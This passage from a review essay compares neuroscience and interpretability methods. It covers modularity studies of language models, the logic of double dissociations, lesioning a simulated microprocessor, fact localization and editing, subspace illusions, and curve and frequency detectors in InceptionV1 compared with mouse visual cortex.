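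Hanna and colleagues then tested whether the circuit for one task could perform another. Median faithfulness was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, but only 0.01 and 0.05 when they tested a circuit on a task of the other kind. When they automatically grouped the tasks by these results, all the formal tasks were placed together, separate from the functional ones. The separation was clearer when they built circuits from whole components or from single units.

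Two circuits that share few connections may still perform each other's tasks if the shared connections are the most important ones. Hanna and colleagues consider testing circuits on each other's tasks a valid measure of similarity because it takes this importance into account. The results support only a weak division between formal and functional mechanisms. A typical formal circuit recovered only about a tenth of the performance on another formal task, far less than we would expect if formal tasks shared a language network.

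Researchers have found greater overlap in the units used by narrower groups of tasks. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), by Kryvosheieva and colleagues, reports such overlap for agreement. Agreement is only one part of grammar, so its units may still overlap little with those used for, say, knowing that roses are flowers.

### Overlap across 46 tasks

Han and colleagues ran the largest of these studies and reported the clearest resemblance to the brain. They argue that a single category of functional tasks is too broad, because the human brain has separate networks for different kinds of reasoning. They tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 8 language tasks, 20 formal reasoning tasks (arithmetic, logic and computer code), 9 physical reasoning tasks and 9 social reasoning tasks.

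Each task consisted of pairs of similar problems with different answers. In one pair, "132 − 129" becomes "130 − 129", and in another, "Ali just won the competition" becomes "Ali just lost the competition", followed by a question about how Ali feels. For each task, Han and colleagues used attribution patching to find the 0.1% of MLP units that contributed most to the correct answer, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 units depending on the model.

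The average overlap was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If each task has 1,000 important units, two tasks share about 229 of them within a domain and about 58 across domains. Two random sets of 1,000 units from a million would share about one. The domains are therefore largely separate, but they still share many more units than expected by chance.

An automatic grouping of the tasks by overlap closely matched the four domains. It scored 0.78, where 0 means chance and 1 means a perfect match.

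Han and colleagues then tested whether the units important for one task also mattered for another. Suppose they have found the units important for matching "this" or "these" with the right noun. They run the model on "The actresses", which takes the verb "stand", but give those units the values they would have on "The actress". If the model now chooses "stands", the units also carry information for subject-verb agreement. Such replacements lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 percentage points within a domain and 2.5 points across domains.

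| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss of accuracy within the domain | Loss of accuracy in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

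The overall averages depend heavily on formal reasoning. Its 20 tasks supply 190 of the 290 possible pairs within a domain, and many of these tasks are closely related, such as the same sums written in digits and in words. Weighting every domain equally lowers the average loss within a domain from 25.9 to 19.1 points. The effect of ablation was weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between 7.9 and 2.0 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.074).

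The size of the losses also depends on the kind of ablation. Values from the altered problem push the model towards a particular wrong answer. In one model, Han and colleagues also replaced activations with their averages, which removes information without supplying a misleading substitute. The loss within formal reasoning fell from 32.9 to 8.0 points, and within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8. Losses were still larger within domains than across them, so there is still evidence for specialization, but losing these units does much less damage than a reader would infer from the main figures.

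To check whether the choice of tasks alone could produce the pattern, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which is about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models and can do the language tasks but not the reasoning ones. Overlap was only slightly higher within domains than across them, and most of that difference came from language. The tasks alone therefore don't produce the full pattern.

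The GPT-2 baseline can't show that the ability to reason produces the modules, because GPT-2 usually gave the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem. Attribution patching depends on differences between the two versions, so it detects little when a model processes them similarly. Models of similar size but different reasoning ability would be a better comparison.

They also considered whether tasks in the same domain share units because their prompts have similar meanings. Four measures of prompt similarity recovered the domains much less well than the units did, scoring between 0.04 and 0.39 compared with 0.78. Tasks in the same domain still shared more units after the researchers allowed for each of these measures.

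Despite the controls, some shared units might help to produce a number or choose between two words, whatever reasoning came before. Attribution patching was applied at the position just before the answer, and most arithmetic answers are numbers, while many physical answers are one of two words, such as "floats" or "sinks". Researchers could test whether the units depend on the form of the answer by asking for the same answers in another form, such as the letters A and B.

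The comparison with the brain is also less direct than the match between domains suggests. Han and colleagues caution that many of these tasks have never been tested in brain scans. They assigned tasks to domains based on what neuroscientists know about each network in general. The four groups are therefore a well-motivated hypothesis about how the brain would divide these tasks, and the results from the models' units are consistent with it.

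Han and colleagues found functional modularity without anatomical modularity. The important units for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, though language units also appeared in early ones. The order of units within a layer is arbitrary, so the domains did not occupy separate regions there either.

### What could explain the disagreement

| Study | How it selected parts | Ablation | Models | Tasks |
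|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Block outputs with the highest t-values, up to 1% | Set to zero | 10 | Language benchmarks; tests of reasoning and social inference |
| Jamaa and colleagues | Block outputs with the highest t-values, 1% | Set to zero | 11 language and 5 vision-language models | 3 theory-of-mind and 3 mathematical or visual benchmarks |
| Tsvilodub and colleagues | Block outputs with the largest t-values in either direction, up to 1% | Set to zero | 20 | 19 to 24 theory-of-mind and pragmatics datasets per model; 2 language benchmarks |
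| Hanna and colleagues | Connections with the largest estimated effects, enough for 85% faithfulness | Everything outside the circuit takes values from an altered input | 5 | 10 short tasks |
| Han and colleagues | MLP units with the largest estimated contributions, 0.1% | Selected units take values from an altered input | 6 | 46 short tasks |

Hanna and colleagues disagree with Han and colleagues less than their conclusions suggest. Hanna and colleagues regarded a median overlap of 0.15 among formal language tasks as low, while Han and colleagues regarded an average overlap of 9.9% among language tasks as substantial. Their results differ more in the overlap with other kinds of task, which was 0.11 in Hanna and colleagues' study but only 1.0% in Han and colleagues'.

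The number of parts in each circuit could explain much of this. Hanna and colleagues included enough connections to perform the task, whereas Han and colleagues kept only the strongest 0.1% of units. When Han and colleagues widened their selection to 5%, overlap across domains rose from 3.0% to 10.2%. Overlap within domains was then only 1.4 times the overlap across domains, about the same as the ratio of 0.15 to 0.11 in Hanna and colleagues' results. This agreement may be partly a coincidence, because the two studies measured different parts of different models, but it still suggests that the strongest units are specialized while much of the rest serves many tasks.

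The choice of language tasks may also matter. Five of Han and colleagues' eight tasks involve agreement, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues' work suggests that different types of agreement share units. Only two of the five formal tasks in Hanna and colleagues' study are mainly about agreement. A network for language as a whole should also link agreement to tasks about word meaning.

The conflict between Jamaa and colleagues and Han and colleagues is harder to resolve. Model size is unlikely to be the main reason, because Jamaa and colleagues also studied four of Han and colleagues' six models. Zeroing doesn't fully explain the conflict either, because Han and colleagues tried it in one of those shared models, Qwen2.5-32B, and still found larger losses within domains than across them, although the loss for social reasoning was only 1.5 points, compared with 0.6 in other domains.

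Three differences remain. Jamaa and colleagues selected units by their responses, whereas attribution patching also accounts for how strongly the answer depends on each unit. They used block outputs, which are partly arbitrary coordinates of the residual stream, whereas Han and colleagues used MLP units. Jamaa and colleagues also tested with longer stories and harder problems, which may require many abilities at once.

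An experiment on the four shared models could separate these explanations. Researchers would select units from both block outputs and MLPs, once with a localizer and once with attribution patching, and test every selection on the short tasks and the longer benchmarks. All versions would use the same number of units, the same ablation method and control units with equally large activations.

If localizers succeeded on MLP units but failed on block outputs, the choice of units would explain the conflict. If only attribution patching succeeded, the problem would be selecting units by their responses. If neither method produced selective damage on the longer benchmarks, the modules Han and colleagues found would apply only to short problems with closely matched alternatives. To test the resemblance to the brain, researchers would need to scan people doing the same tasks and compare the patterns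 of overlap in the brain and the model.

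## Testing lesion and localization methods where the answer can be checked

The five studies of language models disagreed partly because they selected and disabled units in different ways. Nobody knows how functions are divided among those models' units, so researchers can't tell from the results alone which method went wrong. A fairer test is to apply a method to a system whose workings are known or can be traced in full. The reasoning behind most of these methods comes from neuropsychology, the study of what people can and cannot do after brain damage.

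### Single and double dissociations

Neuropsychologists call it a single dissociation when a patient does much better on one task than on another. This is weak evidence for separate modules, because the second task may be harder. For example, someone who can read common words but not rare ones hasn't necessarily lost a module for rare words.

A double dissociation requires two patients with opposite patterns. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, gives the scores of two people with reading disorders:

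| Patient | Abstract words read correctly | Concrete words read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| CAV | 55% | 36% |
| PW | 13% | 67% |

Difficulty can't explain both rows, since abstract words would have to be easier for one patient and harder for the other. A natural explanation is that the brain has separate modules for abstract and concrete words, and that each patient's injury damaged a different one.

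A single system can still produce some opposite patterns. Suppose mild damage leaves one patient with 90% on task 1 and 70% on task 2, while severe damage to the same system leaves another with 10% and 30%. Each patient is better at a different task, but the first outperforms the second on both. Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), follows the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice in excluding this case by also requiring each patient to outperform the other on one of the tasks. CAV and PW meet this requirement because CAV scored 42 points higher than PW on abstract words, and PW scored 31 points higher than CAV on concrete ones. If more damage never improves performance, one system with a single kind of damage cannot produce that result.

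### A double dissociation without separate modules

A system can have more than one kind of damage, however, without having a module for each task. In *Double dissociation without modularity*, David Plaut (1995) demonstrated this with a network that reads words by way of their meaning. He and Shallice had built it earlier, as Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep dyslexia*, describe. It has two pathways to meaning:

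- In the direct pathway, 32 letter units feed 10 hidden units, which feed 98 units that represent features of meaning. This produces a rough version of the word's meaning.
- In the clean-up pathway, the meaning units exchange signals with 10 further units, which gradually pull the rough version towards the exact meaning of a known word.

Further layers turn the meaning into speech sounds. The network learned 20 concrete and 20 abstract words, and its designers gave the concrete words many more features of meaning. The network used both pathways for every word.

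Removing 20% of the connections from the letter units to the hidden units severely impaired the reading of abstract words but largely spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units impaired concrete words more than abstract ones. Concrete words have more features of meaning, so they send stronger signals to the clean-up units and drive most of them close to 0 or 1, whereas abstract words leave many of them near 0.5. Abstract words therefore get less help from the clean-up pathway and depend more on the direct one.

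The reversal appeared only after severe damage to the clean-up pathway. Milder damage there harmed both kinds of word about equally. This may help explain why, when Plaut and Shallice wrote, CAV was the only known patient who read abstract words better.

Plaut also compared individual lesions of the same size. Random damage to either pathway could produce either deficit, so a researcher who picked two striking cases could find a double dissociation even within one pathway. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000), Juola and Plunkett also obtained apparent double dissociations from a network with a single route, and argue that these came from the two tails of a bell curve. Neuropsychology is exposed to this problem because researchers are most likely to study and report on unusual patients.

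Whether Plaut's network lacks modules depends partly on the definition of a module. Bullinaria accepts the result but says the only disagreement is over whether to call the two damaged locations modules. The pathways do have different jobs. One approximates a word's meaning and the other refines it, but neither is dedicated to reading concrete words or abstract words. The lesions therefore revealed a real division in the network, but the standard inference would have misidentified what each part does.

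Small networks can also give misleading lesion results. Bullinaria compared networks with 30 and 100 hidden units that had learned the same mappings. In the smaller network, a single unit's contribution to an output was often larger than the total of all contributions, because the others partly cancelled it. Removing such a unit makes performance fluctuate wildly and can create dissociations in any direction. This was rare with 100 units. Bullinaria recommends using tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as a task needs before interpreting the effects of damage.

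Two networks can show opposite deficits even when only one of them is damaged. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, trained a network to form the past tenses of regular and irregular English verbs. The intact network got all of them right. When they removed 80% of the connections before training, it got 75% of regular verbs right and only 22% of irregular ones. In another version, they left the network intact but often deleted the regular ending from its training examples, to imitate a child who can't hear it well. That network got 38% of regular verbs right and 97% of irregular ones. Anyone who saw only these scores might infer a damaged module for regular verbs, although the deficit came from the training examples.

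### What the undamaged parts do

Inferences from lesions also assume that the undamaged parts keep working as before. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, named this the locality assumption and argued that it is probably false in general. One of her examples is the loss of knowledge about living things. In an earlier model by Farah and McClelland, knowledge of how things look and knowledge of what they do support each other, and knowledge of living things is mostly visual. Damaging the visual units therefore also made it harder to retrieve what animals do, although the units for that knowledge were intact.

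Farah's critics disputed how much this changes. In *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?*, Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997) questioned in what sense her models violate locality at all. Another commentary, *Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994), replied that many neuropsychologists had already stopped relying on the assumption. Plaut stated a third position in his title, *Parallel Distributed-Processing Challenges the Strong Modularity Hypothesis, Not the Locality Assumption* (1994).

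The problem Farah described shows up clearly in language models. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They identified attention heads that copy the name "Mary" to the output. When they ablated these heads, other heads that had contributed little before did much of the copying instead. A researcher judging by the small drop in performance would have underestimated how much the original heads contributed.

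### The defenders' reply

Davies argues that such counterexamples refute the claim that a double dissociation proves a theory, but that neuropsychologists rarely claim this. He concedes that Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced the term in 1955, called double dissociation "what is needed for conclusive proof". But he says that in practice researchers infer the best available explanation, as other scientists do, and that a double dissociation can make one theory more likely than another without proving it.

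His example is the leading theory of memory in the 1960s, which held that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. The patient HM fitted this theory because he had normal short-term memory but couldn't form new long-term memories. Then researchers described KF, who struggled to repeat two digits but learned new material normally. KF's case was strong evidence against the theory, regardless of the correct number of modules. Nick Chater also rejects double dissociation as a general rule for uncovering cognitive structure, but points out that even a single dissociation can challenge a particular model.

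This reply seems right, and it sets a reasonable standard for ablation studies of artificial networks. If ablating one set of units harms arithmetic and ablating another harms grammar, the two tasks could use separate modules, or they could share two stages but rely on each to different degrees. Researchers can't easily tell these explanations apart in a brain, but in an artificial network they can record what each set of units does during both tasks.

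### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested a wider range of methods on a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and an early Atari games console. The chip has 3,510 transistors (electronic switches). They treated the start of three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as three behaviours and analysed the chip as if it were a brain.

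| Analysis | What it appeared to show | What the chip was doing |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | The chip has one physical type; the groups partly reflect roles such as storing a value |
| Removing one transistor at a time | Some transistors are needed for only one game | They carry out simple operations, such as steps in addition, that many programs can use |
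| Relating each transistor's activity to the brightness of the latest pixel | Some transistors are strongly tuned to brightness | The tuned examples had no direct role in setting brightness |
| Correlating pairs among 64 transistors | Transistors are nearly independent | Their joint activity is strongly coordinated |
| Averaging activity within regions | Each region has its own rhythms | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
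| Testing whether one region's past activity predicts another's (Granger causality) | A map of which regions influence which | Some links were real, but the map for Pitfall missed an influence of the accumulator on the registers, both of which store numbers |
| Reducing all activity to six patterns | Some patterns follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | These signals are real but reveal little about how the chip processes information |

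The lesion results most resemble an ablation study. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on any game, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. The remaining 385 were each needed for only one or two games. A transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong supports an operation that the other two games don't need while they start. The usual logic would label it a "Donkey Kong transistor", which is absurd.

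Some of the results were correct. Grouping transistors by their connections picked out ones that store values, and the analyses also identified the clock signal. But a researcher without the circuit diagram couldn't have told these findings apart from the misleading ones, or used them to explain how the processor fetches and carries out instructions.

Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors in their lesion study could have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation, because the behaviour would have isolated one function. The same reasoning favours the short, closely matched tasks in some of the language-model studies over broad benchmarks that mix many abilities.

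A processor is in some ways a poor model of a brain. Jonas and Kording note that brains are slower, noisier and far more parallel, that neurons have many more inputs than transistors, and that brains evolved and were not designed. But they argue that several differences should make the chip easier to study, since it is small, noiseless and open to any experiment. They therefore see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on a brain.

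That answer is stronger for some methods than for others. For 44% of the transistors, removing just one stops every game, whereas most animals survive the loss of a single neuron. Studying the chip by removing one part at a time may therefore fail for reasons that wouldn't apply to a system with more redundancy. The false tuning to brightness is a more general warning, because any part whose activity changes with a stimulus can appear to represent it.

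### Artificial networks as a testing ground

Lindsay proposes artificial networks as a better system than a processor for testing neuroscience's tools. Their units combine weighted inputs, learn from examples and work in parallel, as neurons do, so the networks are more likely to satisfy the tools' assumptions. But methods that depend on random variation between trials, or on oscillations, would need networks with those features added.

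Her procedure grades each combination of a tool and a network:

1. The analysis gives no result that anyone can interpret.
2. It gives some intuition but suggests no experiment.
3. It suggests an experiment that would test the proposed explanation.
4. Researchers run the experiment and it confirms the explanation.

For example, a network learns to recognize digits despite different kinds of visual noise. An analysis earns the third grade by separating the network's activity into patterns related to the digit and patterns related to the noise. If the explanation is correct, removing the noise patterns should improve recognition, and the analysis earns the fourth grade only if this test succeeds. Lindsay wants researchers to choose the tools and networks in advance and publish every outcome, including failures. This is a proposal, and her table of outcomes is illustrative.

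Lindsay disagrees with Jonas and Kording about the value of knowing the answer beforehand. Someone who knows how a system works may steer an analysis towards the right conclusion without noticing, and hand-built examples may contain only the simple mechanisms that people expect. She therefore prefers to test methods on trained networks whose workings are unknown and to check the results with follow-up experiments.

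Other researchers build transformers that contain known circuits. Tracr, a program that David Lindner and colleagues presented in 2023, translates a short human-written program into a transformer's weights. These weights don't resemble those of a trained model, so Rohan Gupta and colleagues built *InterpBench* (2024), a collection of transformers trained to follow a known circuit, with weights more like a normally trained model's. Researchers can then score a circuit-finding method by how many of the known connections it recovers and how many others it wrongly adds.

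Aaron Mueller and colleagues included one of these models in their *MIB* benchmark (2025), alongside ordinary language models. Methods based on attribution patching and on learned masks did best at finding circuits. A second test measured how well methods locate a particular variable inside a model, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain units. The correct circuits in the ordinary models are unknown, so the benchmark scores a circuit by how well it reproduces or changes the model's behaviour, which is a weaker check than comparison with a planted circuit.

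### Locating a fact and changing it

Editing is another way to check localization. If a method has found where a model stores a fact, editing the weights there should change the fact more effectively than editing weights elsewhere. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), by Kevin Meng and colleagues, seemed to show this.

They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they measured the probability of the correct answer, "Seattle", in three runs:

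1. In the normal run, the probability is p.
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the tokens of the subject, "The Space Needle", which lowers the probability to p₀.
3. In the restored run, they kept the noise but put one internal state back to its normal value, which gives p₁.

The noise lowers the probability by p − p₀, and restoring a state raises it by p₁ − p₀. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. When Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of several neighbouring layers at that token, they recovered up to 6.6 points with MLP layers and only 1.6 with attention layers. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject. They then changed individual facts by editing the weights of one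 such MLP, and the success of these edits appeared to confirm the location.

Peter Hase and colleagues tested that last step in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They reasoned that if restoration finds where each fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers where restoration has the largest effect. They found almost no such relationship in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. With Meng and colleagues' editing method, the choice of layer alone explained about 95% of the variation in editing success. Adding the restoration effect for the particular fact raised this by only about 0.1 percentage points. In several other editing problems, it added at most about 3 points.

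The original measurements can still be correct. Restoration identifies a state that carries enough information to recover the answer, while editing requires a place where changed weights can produce a new answer. These places can differ in a transformer because every layer adds its result to the same residual stream. An earlier or later MLP can add a signal for "Rome" even if the model normally retrieves "Seattle" elsewhere. A successful edit therefore doesn't confirm that the model normally retrieves the fact at that location unless edits at other locations fail.

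The Transmitter's *Trading places* essay draws a lesson for both fields from such findings. Neuroscientists commonly conclude that neurons are responsible for a function if stimulating or silencing them changes behaviour in a specific way. That conclusion is too strong if weights outside the identified part can change the same behaviour.

### Localization illusions

An intervention can also create a route that the network doesn't normally use. Researchers often change activations only along one direction, since features need not line up with single units. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda (2023) showed how this can go wrong in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*

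Three units are enough to reproduce the problem. Let a network receive a number x and compute

a = x, b = 0, c = x, output = 2b + c

The network passes x to the output through c alone. Unit a also holds x but has no connection to the output, and b could affect the output but is always 0. For x = 1, the activations (a, b, c) are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. For x = 5, they are (5, 0, 5) and the output is 5.

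Suppose a researcher believes that x is stored in the direction (1, 1, 0), in which a and b rise together. To test this, the researcher runs the network on 1 and replaces only the part of the activations along this direction with its value from the run on 5. The two runs differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of that difference along (1, 1, 0) is (2, 2, 0). The activations become (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap works perfectly, although the unit that really carries x hasn't changed.

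The intervention works because a differs between the inputs and the chosen direction ties b to a, which activates an otherwise inactive route. Two checks expose the illusion. First, no ordinary input gives b a value of 2, so the intervention has put the network into an unnatural state. Second, if the researcher swaps a and b completely instead of along one direction, the activations become (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1.

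Makelov and colleagues found such directions in GPT-2 small for the task with Mary and John, and in the larger GPT-2 XL for factual recall. They also showed that these directions are closely related to the kind of edits Meng and colleagues used, which could explain why edits succeed in layers that restoration doesn't single out. In the task with names, they also found a direction that agreed with what earlier work had established about the circuit, so they don't reject the technique altogether.

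In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it can include even intuitive and desirable explanations. They also attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how Makelov's group trained and evaluated its directions. Both groups agree on the arithmetic of cases like the one above, but they disagree about how often it matters and when a direction with an inactive part should count as a false explanation. Researchers can reduce the risk of a false explanation without settling that dispute by checking whether the altered activations resemble natural ones and whether the explanation predicts the results of other interventions.

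The Transmitter's essay also warns that dimensionality reduction, which compresses many activations into a few patterns, can describe a model well on its training data but fail on data of a different kind. A description that holds only for the examples used to find it does not yet explain the mechanism.

### The cost of finding a complete circuit

The number of possible combinations of parts is another obstacle, and better controls can't remove it. If either of two units can produce an answer on its own, ablating one at a time has no effect, and only ablating both reveals that they matter. A layer with 1,000 units contains 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million sets of three. Testing every subset of n units takes 2ⁿ experiments, or about 10³⁰ for 100 units.

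A cleverer search may not avoid this. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham showed that many versions of the circuit discovery problem are intractable. According to an essay in The Transmitter, a comprehensive understanding of circuits requires, in the worst case, a number of interventions that grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and settling for an approximate understanding doesn't avoid this difficulty. The essay calls these barriers "insurmountable".

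That word describes the problem of guaranteeing an answer for every network better than it describes everyday research. Worst-case results cover networks whose circuits are as hard to find as possible, and circuits in a trained network may be much easier to find. Attribution patching avoids the exponential search by estimating the effect of each connection separately, but it can miss backup units like the pair above. A circuit found this way can reproduce a behaviour, but researchers need further evidence before they claim that it is the only one that does or that it includes every part involved.

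## The visual-cortex hierarchy in studies of image-recognition circuits

Some of the most thoroughly traced circuits are in the image classifier InceptionV1. The textbook picture of the visual cortex, which goes from edges to shapes to objects, is an obvious guide to what such a network might contain. Part of that picture was certain to hold because designers built it into these networks, but whether the rest holds depends on training.

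### Simple and complex cells

Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Simple cells responded to an edge or bar with a particular orientation at a particular place. Complex cells also responded to a particular orientation, but kept responding when the edge or bar shifted slightly.

Hubel and Wiesel proposed wiring that would produce the responses of both simple and complex cells. A simple cell adds up signals from cells that each respond to one small spot in a row of spots. A complex cell receives signals from several simple cells that prefer the same orientation at neighbouring positions, and it responds if any of them does.

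A picture with three rows and four columns is enough to show the idea. Each pixel is 0 (dark) or 1 (light), and there is one simple cell for each of the three boundaries between columns. In every row, the cell subtracts the pixel on its left from the pixel on its right. It adds up the three differences and passes on whatever exceeds 2:

S = max(0, Σ (right − left) − 2)

C = max(S₁, S₂, S₃)

| Picture | S₁ | S₂ | S₃ | Complex cell C |
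|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light begins at column 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Light begins at column 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Light begins at column 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Light begins at row 2 (a horizontal edge) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A vertical edge only one row tall gives a sum of 1, which is too small to activate any simple cell. A simple cell therefore responds only when its inputs line up, while the complex cell responds to the edge at any of the three positions.

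For decades the evidence for this wiring was indirect, because researchers could rarely measure both the responses and the connections of the same neurons. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, used both kinds of data from part of a mouse's V1. They scored how much the images that excite a neuron can differ, on a scale where an ideal simple cell gets 0 and an ideal complex cell gets 1. In 706 connected pairs, the receiving neuron scored 0.16 higher than the sending one on average, compared with 0.14 in pairs that ran close together without connecting. This supports the proposal, but the difference between the two averages is small and the pairs involve only 19 sending neurons. The neurons' scores also formed a continuous range instead of two separate groups.

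### From the neocognitron to convolutional networks

In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima turned the proposal into a working network, the neocognitron. It alternates layers of S-cells and C-cells, named after simple and complex cells. An S-cell detects a pattern in a small patch, and copies of it with the same weights cover the whole image. A C-cell responds if any of several neighbouring copies does. The next layer of S-cells then detects combinations of these patterns. The S-cells learned their patterns from unlabelled examples, whereas Fukushima fixed the connections to the C-cells.

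Convolutional networks kept the small patches and copied weights but learned by gradient descent. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained one this way to read handwritten digits from postal codes. Many later networks also have pooling layers, which often pass on the largest of several neighbouring activations, as the complex cell in the example does.

The designers of a convolutional network have each unit read a small patch of the layer below, share weights across positions, and build in some tolerance to shifts in position. This design also makes later units cover more of the image. If every filter is 3 wide and moves one step at a time, a unit in the first layer covers 3 pixels across, one in the second covers 5 and one in the third covers 7, whatever the weights are. Finding that later units cover more of the image and tolerate larger shifts is therefore weak evidence that training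 produced a hierarchy like the brain's. Training determines which patterns the units detect, how later units combine them, and which ones affect the network's answer.

Olah and colleagues describe it as widely accepted that networks trained on natural images learn edge detectors called Gabor filters in their first layer. These filters are small striped patterns that respond to lines of one orientation. But Bruno Olshausen and David Field had obtained similar filters in 1996 without any hierarchy. Their method only had to encode patches of natural images with few active units at a time. The match with simple cells in the visual cortex may therefore reflect the structure of natural images more than a common design.

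### How InceptionV1 assembles a curve detector

Researchers disagreed about whether units beyond the first layer detect anything a person could name. Olah and colleagues chose curve detectors as a test case because curves are only slightly more complex than edges. InceptionV1's mixed3b layer has units that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each unit to a different orientation.

These curve detectors get most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects an earlier curve detector to a later one, with one weight for each relative position. If the two prefer the same orientation, the positive weights themselves form a curve. The later unit adds up evidence for a short piece of curve at each point along a longer one, much as a simple cell adds up spots along a line. Weights from earlier detectors with the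 opposite orientation are negative. From one unit to the next, the pattern of weights rotates with the preferred orientation.

Olah and colleagues offer seven arguments that these units detect curves. Four concern the units' responses to synthesized images, photographs, drawn curves and rotated photographs. The other three concern connections: the weights amount to a method for finding curves, later units use the results to detect circles and spirals, and a hand-built copy behaves similarly. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of that copy by hand. Its responses to drawn curves approximated those of the original units across a range of radii and orientations.

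*Curve Detectors*, an earlier article in the same series, examines one unit in detail. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the unit had responded to them. The images that activated it strongly contained curves, while those with activations near zero contained straight lines or no arcs. Simple drawings of curves could raise the unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs.

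The evidence is less clear for weak activations. The unit was active in 11% of cases, mostly weakly. When the article weights each case by activation size, clear and imperfect curves account for only 55% of the total. The article attributes the remainder to labelling errors and noisy images. By visualizing which earlier units drove the response, it finds subtle curves in many of these images. That check uses the network's own earlier features, so it isn't fully independent. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could also shift the activation by several standard deviations.

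Expecting edges, then parts, then objects helped here because it gave researchers an idea of where to look for the simpler features that a unit combines. It also helped in higher layers. Across three layers, InceptionV1 has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right, which inhibit each other. Later units respond to heads facing either way. This repeats the step from simple to complex cells, except that it emerged in training without a designer specifying the two cases.

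A car detector in a middle layer likewise responds to windows above wheels. But in the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and suggest that it saves units because cars and dogs rarely appear together. The network does combine parts into an object, but a researcher who expected a purer car unit at every later stage would lose track of the car feature.

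The curve family also extends beyond single units. The original detectors left gaps in the range of orientations, and Liv Gorton's *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find more curve features, which fill some of those gaps.

### A detector that the textbook picture did not predict

While systematically going through InceptionV1's early layers, the same research group found 15 units that respond when one side of an image patch contains fine detail (high frequency) and the other is smooth or blurred (low frequency). According to *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), nobody on the team would have predicted them.

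High-low frequency detectors combine two groups of units from the preceding layer, one that responds to fine detail and one that responds to smooth regions, both largely regardless of orientation. Each detector has positive weights from the first group on one side and from the second group on the other, and negative weights from each group on the opposite side. All the detectors use the same two groups in different spatial arrangements.

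Units that detect changes in detail matter because a camera often leaves the background out of focus, so such a change may mark the edge of an object. Of the 20 units in the next layer with the strongest connections to these detectors, 8 help to detect boundaries. Similar detectors appeared in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a residual network, always 29% to 33% of the way through the layers.

In 2020 Olah and colleagues wrote that if a feature first found in artificial networks later turned up in brains, it would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality, the hypothesis that different networks form similar features. Some neuroscientists had suggested to them that high-low frequency detectors might be such a feature. Ding and colleagues have since reported a close parallel to these detectors in mice.

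Researchers showed mice 5,100 photographs, recorded thousands of V1 neurons and trained convolutional networks overnight to predict the responses. For each neuron, they used the networks to synthesize 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible, while each was predicted to evoke at least 85% of the response to the neuron's best image. The next day, they showed the mice images made this way and recorded the same neurons. The responses averaged 75% of the response to the best image, fairly close to the prediction.

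For many neurons to respond strongly, one part of their patch of the image had to contain a fixed pattern, while the other could contain different pieces of a preferred texture. Ding and colleagues tested this description by building new images from it. These evoked 86% as much response as the original synthesized images, whereas images with texture throughout evoked only 31%. About 77% of neurons preferred finer detail in the texture part than in the fixed part.

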